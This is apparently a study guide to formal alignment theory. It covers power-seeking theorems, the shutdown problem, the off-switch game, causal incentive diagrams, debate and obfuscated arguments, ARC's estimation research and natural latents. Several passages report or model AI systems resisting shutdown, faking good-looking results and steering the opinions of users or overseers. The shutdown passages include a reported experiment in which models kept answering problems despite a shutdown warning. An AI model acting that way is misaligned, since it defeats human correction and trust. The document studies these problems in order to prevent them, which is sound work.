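Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by considering all the goals compatible with it, meaning those that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Rewards for states the agent never visited don't affect that behaviour, so swapping them turns one compatible goal into another. The agent then meets a new situation, from which it can't return to any familiar state. Shutdown gives its reward only once, while the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. If $n$ such states are reachable and the agent cares enough about the future, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals with a strict preference favour avoiding shutdown.

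To turn this into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal at random. This is doubtful, because the coin agent applied a pattern it had learned, "move right", to unfamiliar levels rather than valuing them at random. They list this assumption among those that need further work, along with non-negative rewards and the complete break from familiar states.

Experiments so far don't settle the matter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 still managed to answer more problems in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers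 at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The original task told the models to finish the problems, so the resistance may have come from conflicting instructions rather than a general tendency to keep options open. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are also more than a year old.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, seems to give the fairest assessment of the claim that power is useful for most goals. Using decision trees and utilities for final outcomes, he finds some truth in the claim, but many pairs of options can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

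### The shutdown problem

Even if most goals favour avoiding shutdown, developers might be able to choose one that doesn't. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined this possibility in 2015. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises their requirements, the agent should:

- shut down when someone presses a button
- not prevent anyone from pressing the button
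- not cause anyone to press it
- ensure that any new agents it creates are also corrigible
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They found no utility function that met all of these requirements. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent. If shutdown is worth less than 10, the agent has a reason to disable the shutdown button, and if it is worth more, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. If it is worth exactly 10, the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to interfere with the button, but also none to repair it or build successors that respect it.

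Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty does not depend on the agent having a utility function. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These choices change only the probability of a press. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 4:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
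| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Leave alone | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Thornley's proof replaces these numbers with assumptions about preferences. The assumptions include transitivity, a preference for higher chances of better outcomes, and planning by backward induction, in which the agent predicts its later choices before making its current one. The proof also assumes that the agent is indifferent to the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to continue will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers shutdown will try to get it pressed.

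### Preferences that permit shutdown

Each way around the theorem gives up one of its assumptions. Developers could try to make the agent dislike tampering. If tampering subtracted 2 from an option's value in the example, preventing the press would be worth 7.4 and leaving the button alone would be best. Thorstad compares this kind of agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. For this approach to work, the dislike would have to be strong enough and cover every form of tampering, including persuasion.

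Thornley prefers to give up completeness. In 2025 he proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. They can prefer one ten-day history to another, but not a ten-day history to a five-day one. Under some further conditions, he proved that such an agent ignores how its actions change the probability of each length. Suppose an honest plan earns 5 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, each with probability 1/2. A second plan spends some effort on blocking the shutdown button, so it earns only 4 or 9, but it raises the chance of late shutdown to 90%. An agent that maximizes expected earnings prefers the second plan, by 8.5 to 7.5. Thornley's agent compares the plans at each length separately, finds the honest one better at both, and chooses it.

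Thorstad objects that proposals for solving the shutdown problem have a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents less useful. Whether that loss of usefulness is justified depends on how strongly trained agents would resist shutdown without these measures.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general impossibility result for partially observable environments in which the agent can switch itself off or rewire itself. If the agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, no reward function meets all five requirements in every such environment. The basic difficulty is that a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown request outweighs a task worth 50 but not a task worth 200, which another environment may offer.

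The proposed solution is to use several rewards in strict order of priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. No amount of task reward can then outweigh obedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for utilities in which no quantity of one good makes up for the loss of another. But under strict priority, the agent would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely. A practical design would have to ignore very small differences in the higher-priority rewards, which reintroduces trade-offs.

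*Corrigibility Transformation* has a more positive result, a way to modify a goal so that the agent has no reason to resist an update to it. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block the update without penalty, and receives this predicted reward when it accepts the update. If an update would lower its reward from 10 to 6, the agent still receives 10 for accepting, so it gains nothing by resisting. Unlike some earlier proposals, the method allows for agents that know they exist and can be changed. Developers must still get a trained system to adopt the modified goal, and the theorem does not show how.

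### The off-switch game

An agent might also allow shutdown because it is unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and the human knows which:

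| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot does best by letting the human decide, because it learns from the human's choice whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, letting the human decide is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

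If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, letting the human decide is worth $7 - 10e$, which is better than acting at once only if $e$ is below 0.3. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 0.05. A more confident robot therefore tolerates less human error, and one that is completely sure won't defer to anybody who might be wrong. Sometimes this is sensible, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

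The off-switch game is a game of incomplete information, in which a player knows something relevant that another doesn't. Game theorists call this private information the player's type. Here, the human's type is the action's value to them. A strategy specifies a move for every type. One strategy for the human is "allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad".

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The robot deferring and the human choosing correctly is one equilibrium. In another, worse equilibrium, the robot acts at once and the human would always press the switch if asked. The robot can't gain by asking, since it would get 0 instead of 4, and the human can't gain by changing a choice that never arises. A stronger condition, subgame perfection, requires sensible choices even in situations that the players never reach. It rules out the worse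 equilibrium because a human who was asked about a good action would allow it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* points out that all this depends on a robot that is already trying to maximise the human's utility. Creating such a robot is a large part of the alignment problem.

### When the agent has different interests

Economists use principal–agent models to study what happens when a principal hires an agent who wants different things. The principal cannot see everything the agent does and has to decide what to reward.

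Suppose careful work costs the agent 2 and produces a good result 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and produces one 50% of the time. The principal pays a bonus $b$ for a result that looks good. The agent works carefully if $0.9b - 2$ is at least $0.5b$, so a bonus of 5 is enough. Now suppose the agent can instead spend 1 to make any result look good. Faking earns $b - 1$, which is more than $0.9b - 2$ for every bonus, so raising the bonus never helps. But if an audit catches half of the fakes, faking earns only $0.5b - 1$, and a bonus of 5 is enough again.

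Developers have a similar problem when they reward an AI system for answers that look good to evaluators. The model suggests improving what evaluators can detect before strengthening the reward. It fits training less well than employment, because employees already want to be paid, whereas training can change what a system wants.

There can also be several principals, each with its own AI agent. Levine describes work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on whether the principals can change their agents' options and incentives so that no principal ends up worse off, even if nobody can predict how the agents will play. In some games, they can. Questions about agents that can read each other's source code belong to the logic of self-reference.

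### Reading incentives from a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. It distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. Suppose 20% of a platform's users hold strong political opinions. The platform shows a certain video to 90% of these users and to 10% of the others, and the video changes nobody's mind. Among 1,000 users, 180 of the 260 who see it have strong opinions, so

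$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{video}) = 69\%.$$

If the platform instead shows the video to users chosen at random, only 20% of its viewers have strong opinions:

$$P(\text{strong} \mid do(\text{video})) = 20\%.$$

The notation $do$ means that someone sets a variable from outside, which removes the arrows into it in the causal graph and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. An agent planning its actions needs to know the probabilities of outcomes under such interventions.

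A causal influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to the graph. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a diagram with one decision $D$, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable $X$ only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility $U$:

$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

If there is such a path, some choice of probabilities and utilities for that graph creates the incentive.

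Consider a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts can change users' opinions, and their opinions affect what they click on later:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{later opinions} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The system can therefore have an incentive to change people's opinions, but it has no incentive to control their original opinions, because no arrow leads from its decision to them.

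Suppose balanced posts get 5 clicks today and 5 tomorrow. Polarising posts get 4 today, but they change users' opinions and get 8 tomorrow. The system chooses the polarising posts because they get 12 clicks in total rather than 10. If opinions stayed fixed, these posts would get 4 clicks tomorrow and lose by 8 to 10, so the system chooses them only because of their effect on opinions. The platform could instead reward the system for the clicks expected if opinions stayed fixed. No causal path from the posts to the reward would then run through users' later opinions, and the system would choose balanced posts.

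The graph alone can't show whether an incentive exists or how strong it is, since that depends on the numbers. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects, because posts can still change opinions when the system gains nothing from it. The conclusion also depends on the diagram being accurate. If the platform later retrains its prediction model on new clicks, changed opinions could affect future rewards, and the diagram would again have a path through opinions to reward. The criterion describes an agent that maximises the stated utility, so it may not apply to a trained system whose learned goal differs from its reward, which was also Turner's concern.

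*Human Control* (2023) applies these diagrams to shutdown. The AI's first decision can influence the human's request, and its second decision determines whether it obeys:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

Here $H$ is the request, $S$ is whether the system shuts down, and $U$ is the human's utility. The diagram shows that obedience at $D_2$ is not enough, because at $D_1$ the system could hide bad news so that the human never asks it to stop.

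### What to read first

An undergraduate who has taken a first course in probability can read the off-switch paper, except for the calculations with noisy humans, and can follow the swapping argument in the opening pages of Turner and Tadepalli's paper. Turner's explainer is also accessible, but uses a different argument, that each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Reading small causal influence diagrams requires only conditional probability and the ability to trace arrows. An introductory game theory course covers Nash equilibrium, incomplete information and principal–agent models. The Fields Institute course has no formal prerequisites and teaches multi-agent games in its seventh week and causal models of incentives, power-seeking and corrigibility in its tenth.

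The full proofs by Turner and colleagues require more reinforcement learning theory, including visit distributions, the long-run behaviour of Markov chains, and what happens to optimal policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Krakovna and Kramar's proof is a good intermediate step because it is only a few pages long and the only graduate analysis it uses is the monotone convergence theorem. Results about what trained agents will do also require a theory of how learned goals generalise, which reinforcement learning theory does not yet provide.

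A useful first project is to program a small Markov decision process, draw thousands of random reward functions, solve the Bellman equation for each, and count how often the best policy avoids shutdown. Splitting the shutdown state into several states, or giving similar states similar rewards, shows how much this frequency depends on the assumptions.

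## How are complexity theory, interactive proofs and cryptography used in alignment theory?

In the principal–agent example, a bonus for good results worked only when an audit caught enough of the faked ones. Complexity theorists study how much an auditor can check when the agent is far more capable than the auditor. They call the auditor a verifier and model it as a program that runs in polynomial time. The complexity classes below differ in how much help the verifier gets.

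| Class | What the verifier gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Only the question | Is this number prime? |
| NP | A short proof that the answer is yes | Can three colours fill this map so that no neighbours match? |
| PSPACE | A conversation with a powerful prover it doesn't trust | Can the first player force a win in Go, with a limit on turns? |
| NEXP | An exponentially long proof, of which it can read only small parts | Can three colours fill a vast map that a short program describes? |

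PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, which contains P. Researchers expect the three classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

A conversation of this kind is an interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and a prover says they have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or not according to a coin flip, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they match. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

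Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs with one prover cover all of PSPACE. His method needs a mathematical description of the whole computation, which doesn't exist for a question like "is this contract fair?" Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box. Adding a second prover who argues against the first avoids this problem.

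### A million steps in 20 rounds

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. Suppose one system, Alice, says that a computation of 1,048,576 steps ends in "yes", and the other, Bob, says it ends in "no". Alice states the full contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. If her answer is wrong, either that midpoint is wrong or the second half doesn't lead from it to "yes", so at least one half contains an error. Bob picks a half with an error, Alice states its midpoint, and they continue. Since 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, a single step remains after 20 rounds, and the judge checks it. If Alice is right and stays honest, every half is correct and she wins.

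The same argument shows that debate covers PSPACE. A computer with $s$ bits of memory has at most $2^s$ memory states. A computation that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever, so one that finishes takes fewer than $2^s$ steps. About $s$ rounds of halving therefore reach a single step. If $s$ is polynomial in the length of the question, then the number of rounds, the length of each message and the judge's work are polynomial too. Debates of polynomial length cover nothing beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying every possible exchange, reusing the same memory for each.

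Irving and colleagues write a debate about a question $q$ as a formula:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots).$$

Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a response, and so on until the judge $H$ accepts. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, the formula describes NP.

Cross-examination extends debate to problems in NEXP. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced it in *Writeup* after running debates between people on physics puzzles, where dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Under cross-examination, a debater can question a separate copy of the opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. In theory, this lets one debater, Alice, defend a proof too long to write down by answering questions about any part of it. Her opponent, Bob, names a place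 where the proof goes wrong, and copies of Alice that can't communicate must give consistent answers about the lines involved.

The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for Bob's choice, one for the gate's value and two for the values of its inputs. Proving that some problems need much more would be hard. A proof that the judge must read at least $\log_2 n + 6$ bits for a problem in NP with $n$ input bits would also show that the problem requires circuits of at least $8n$ gates, and the best such bound so far is about $5n$.

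### When nobody can find the error

Bob has to know which half of the computation contains the error. He could rerun a computation of a million steps to find out, but a problem in PSPACE may take exponentially many, so the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest opponent can exploit.

Suppose $x$ is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to learn that $x$ is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known fast method finds them. He knows that one of Alice's statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses at every round, his chance of having guessed correctly every time after 20 rounds is about one in a million.

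This is an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct such arguments for every physics question in their study. A judge might learn to distrust the factoring trick, but the physics arguments looked much like honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. *Debate update* concludes that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion holds unless many steps are flawed.

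Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob reads it and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows like $T\log T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The theorem requires that the argument has polynomial length, that people could have checked it in full, and that the debaters can predict human judgements.

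People don't always give the same answer, so a further theorem allows each judgement to be random. It requires that changing the answer probabilities by a small amount $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$. The number of judgements grows like $K^2$. In a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, Alice might predict that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters and compares the result with her prediction. The method saves little when every step matters, since $K$ can be as large as $T$.

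### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Debate is attractive mainly because the debaters expand only a small part of a huge argument, and writing everything out loses that advantage. In prover–estimator debate, Alice again breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward depends on the size of his error. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice cannot reliably gain by challenging him.

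Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) prove two results about this protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. First, an honest Alice can earn at least a fixed positive amount if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, for some fixed $\rho$, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. Second, Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's average reward with computing power not much greater than hers, even if her argument is unstable. But the computation he needs grows like $2^{3q}$ in the number of parts $q$, which is about a billion for ten parts. This guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy has to be built to suit Alice's.

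The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026. They then worked with Brown-Cohen to design a simpler protocol, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 studies support a claim by listing 66 that she says do. If most of the studies don't support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of finding an error. If she had listed only 50 studies, a single error would overturn her argument, and his chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The new protocol lets Bob win outright by showing that her argument is this fragile.

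For a general argument, Bob gives each part $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$. Every set $B$ of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that allows this:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such } B.$$

With 66 supporting studies, a weight of 1/17 on each gives $\rho = 66/17$, or about 3.9. With 50 studies, each needs a weight of 1, so $\rho = 50$. Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors form one of the sets $B$, so he finds an error with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels of argument, his chance of finding one is at least $1/\rho^d$.

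With five levels, 99 parts at each and $\rho = 4$, one run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 4,700 runs raise that chance to 99%, whereas the full argument has 9.5 billion statements at its lowest level. Bob doesn't have to know which parts are false, and his strategy works on every question, whatever Alice does. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a robust argument and knows the answers to its parts.

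Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. In the earlier computation, each stretch is correct only if both halves are, so $\rho = 2$, and with 20 levels $\rho^d$ is $2^{20}$. If Bob can't locate the error himself, finding it takes on the order of a million judgements, which is no better than checking every step. The new protocols therefore make debate safe against obfuscation by rejecting delicate arguments, including correct ones, which confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected.

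Robust arguments may not need a debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They construct interactive proofs with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. For example, if a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, 300 random checks miss all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time. The harder part of their work is making the prover commit to its answers before the checks.

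### What experiments have found

In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested debate on a classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59% with random pixels and 89% when two debaters chose them. An early experiment with people, using short debates about stories, found no benefit, but in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't read the story. They attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to letting judges ask questions. The title of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives its main finding. Developers have also used a similar method at scale for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. None of these experiments tests the stability theorems. Testing them would require measuring how sensitive real arguments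 are.

### Estimating what a network will do

Debate checks a system's answers, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate from a network's weights how often it would do something catastrophic. Random tests rarely reveal a very rare failure, and a full proof about a large network may be infeasible. A heuristic argument estimates the probability by treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. If a failure requires two internal conditions, each of which holds for one input in 10,000, the first estimate is one in 100 million. Learning that the conditions always occur together would raise it to one in 10,000.

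ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory. A whole number scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score up to $2^{30}$. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score $+1$, sampling gives an estimate of 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble these. A heuristic estimator treats the unseen scores as cancelling out, so it divides the observed total of 40 by $2^{30}$ and gets almost exactly zero. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is about 0.00003 in size, so the heuristic estimate is much closer.

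In 2025 ARC made beating random sampling its main goal, as Eric Neyman explains in *ARC progress update*. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network architecture, some estimator that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. One method passes a description of the distribution of values from layer to layer. For instance, if the input to a unit that computes $\max(0,z)$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, we can calculate without running the unit that its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights.

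Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. For trained networks, ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle that a very surprising pattern always has an explanation. Neyman proposed a precise version for reversible circuits in 2025. For example, a reversible circuit that maps 30 bits to 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, about 1,000 of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, so it would be an enormous coincidence if none did. The conjecture, stated for circuits of every size, is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts a short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. This resembles NP, except that the explanation needn't be a proof, since the verifier may also accept explanations for a few circuits that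 lack the property.

ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. It has made more progress on random networks, but safety depends on trained ones. Standard cryptographic hardness assumptions also imply that no efficient inspection of a finished model is guaranteed to find everything hidden in it, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it.

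### Who is hiring

Geoffrey Irving, an author of most of the debate papers, left UK AISI in 2026 and started Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory, experiments and automated research. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invites theorists to apply as research scientists if they agree that alignment work must move quickly. It pays more than universities and nonprofits usually do, but doesn't match the equity at leading AI companies. Its founding announcement lists Daniel Murfet among its senior scientists. He gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics for alignment research.

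AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme, according to MATS's profile of Alex Holness-Tofts, who led its strategy and operations. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving encourages experienced research directors to apply for his old job and recommends the institute to people early in their careers. ARC's executive director, who recently returned to the post, expects ARC to grow rapidly. An earlier ARC hiring call asked for a theoretical background. ARC also wants academics to extend its estimators to the kinds of function they already know well, which a specialist could do without changing jobs.

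### How much complexity theory to learn

A first course in the theory of computation, up to PSPACE, is enough for the 2018 debate paper. Michael Sipser's textbook, which Irving and colleagues cite, covers the result they rely on. The 2023 paper also uses oracles and some probability. Li and colleagues' protocol is probably the best place to start on current research, because its main proof takes about a page and uses only basic probability and linear programming duality. Prover–estimator debate also requires game theory and online convex optimisation. Chen and colleagues assume a graduate course in interactive proofs. ARC's work on random networks depends more on probability than on complexity classes.

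To get past the limit that Li and colleagues proved, a protocol would have to use some structure in human judgement or Bob's own ability to solve problems. How to do either is an open problem. A smaller project is to choose a rule for combining evidence, such as "at least four of seven reviewers agree, including one of the two specialists", and compute its sensitivity with a linear programming package. One could then simulate Bob's random choices to measure how often he catches a false conclusion, and vary the rule slightly to see which changes make an argument too fragile to debate.

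## How does information theory define abstractions and world models?

A human judge can check a debater's claim only if the claim uses concepts that people have. An AI might predict the world well using concepts of its own, with nothing inside it that matches "diamond" or "consent". People then couldn't read its beliefs or give it goals in familiar terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures, so good predictions alone don't show that an AI shares our concepts. Several researchers are looking for conditions under which different minds must share concepts.

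### Shared information

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, uses a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then a random choice between two on that topic: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Each word has an entropy of 2 bits, because it could equally well be any of four. Two words together have an entropy of only 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice within it. Their mutual information is the difference,

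$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Here it is $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ bit, which is the topic. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X) = H(X,Y) - H(X)$ is the average surprise that remains in $Y$ for someone who has seen $X$, and here it is also 1 bit.

Once someone knows the topic, the first word gives no further help in guessing the second. The two words $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then conditionally independent given the topic $\Lambda$, which means that for every topic $\lambda$

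$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, like the topic here. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts of the system are independent of one another given the latent.
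- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to recover the latent.

The topic both mediates between the words and is redundant. The pair "topic and first word" also mediates, but it isn't redundant because it can't be recovered from the second word. A constant is redundant because it can be recovered from any word, but it doesn't mediate.

Their central theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. To prove this for two parts, suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. The parts are independent given $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Since both equal $\Lambda'$, $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$, which is possible only if it is constant given $\Lambda$. Therefore $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

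Real cases are approximate. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the mutual information that remains between the parts given $\Lambda$, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the largest uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing one part. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. Either batch also gives an estimate of the bias, usually to within two percentage points. But neither gives its exact value, so Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines this majority exactly. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about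 it. With $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit when nothing is known. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to 50%.

The choice of parts matters. If each part were a single flip, redundancy would fail, because one flip reveals little about the bias.

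### Translating between two minds

Suppose Alice and Bob each model the same two parts of the world and make the same predictions about them, and each model has a latent that mediates between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

One direction follows from the central theorem, since Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the other direction, Bob could use either part alone as his latent, because the parts are trivially independent given one of them. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each part. In the word example, if Bob's latent is "topic and first word", Alice can recover her topic from it. If both have natural latents, each latent determines the other. The error bound carries over, so small failures of mediation or redundancy cause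 only small failures of translation.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also covers only those parts of the world where the agents' predictions agree, which is a serious limitation for alignment because people would most want a translation where an AI predicts better than they do.

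Exact natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two fair coins agree 90% of the time. They share about 0.53 bits of information, but only a constant function of one coin always equals a function of the other. If we take the first coin as the latent, mediation is exact, but redundancy fails because knowing the second coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first. If we take a constant, redundancy is exact, but mediation fails because the 0.53 shared bits remain unexplained. An exact natural latent exists only when the parts have some quantity in common and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest temperature in a gas at equilibrium as an approximate example. It can be estimated from any moderately large region, and distant regions have little else in common.

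### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles many concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. Ordinary compression makes the whole archive as short as possible, even if the result is unreadable, while condensation tries to minimize the total text fetched for each set of questions. This favors putting information shared by several questions in its own notebook.

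Kirchner's three words show how this works. The table gives the number of bits a clerk must fetch to report different words:

| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last system is a perfect condensation, because the amount of information read always equals the entropy of the answer. Eisenstat proved that, for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions hold the same information in any two perfect condensations of the same data. An approximate version of the theorem covers nearly perfect systems. A single natural latent is a simple case, with one notebook tagged for every part.

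Perfect condensation can be impossible, as with two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so they have no information in common to put in a shared notebook. Storing each separately takes 3 bits in total, although any two determine the third. Storing only the two flips means fetching 2 bits to answer the 1-bit question of whether they match. Demski also objects that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that fetching every notebook with a matching tag is an artificial model of thought.

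### Do real data and networks meet the conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that concepts converge. Children learn a word from a few examples, networks contain many features that people can interpret, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. These observations motivate the theory, but they don't measure mediation or redundancy, and networks could converge for other reasons, such as similar architectures and training data.

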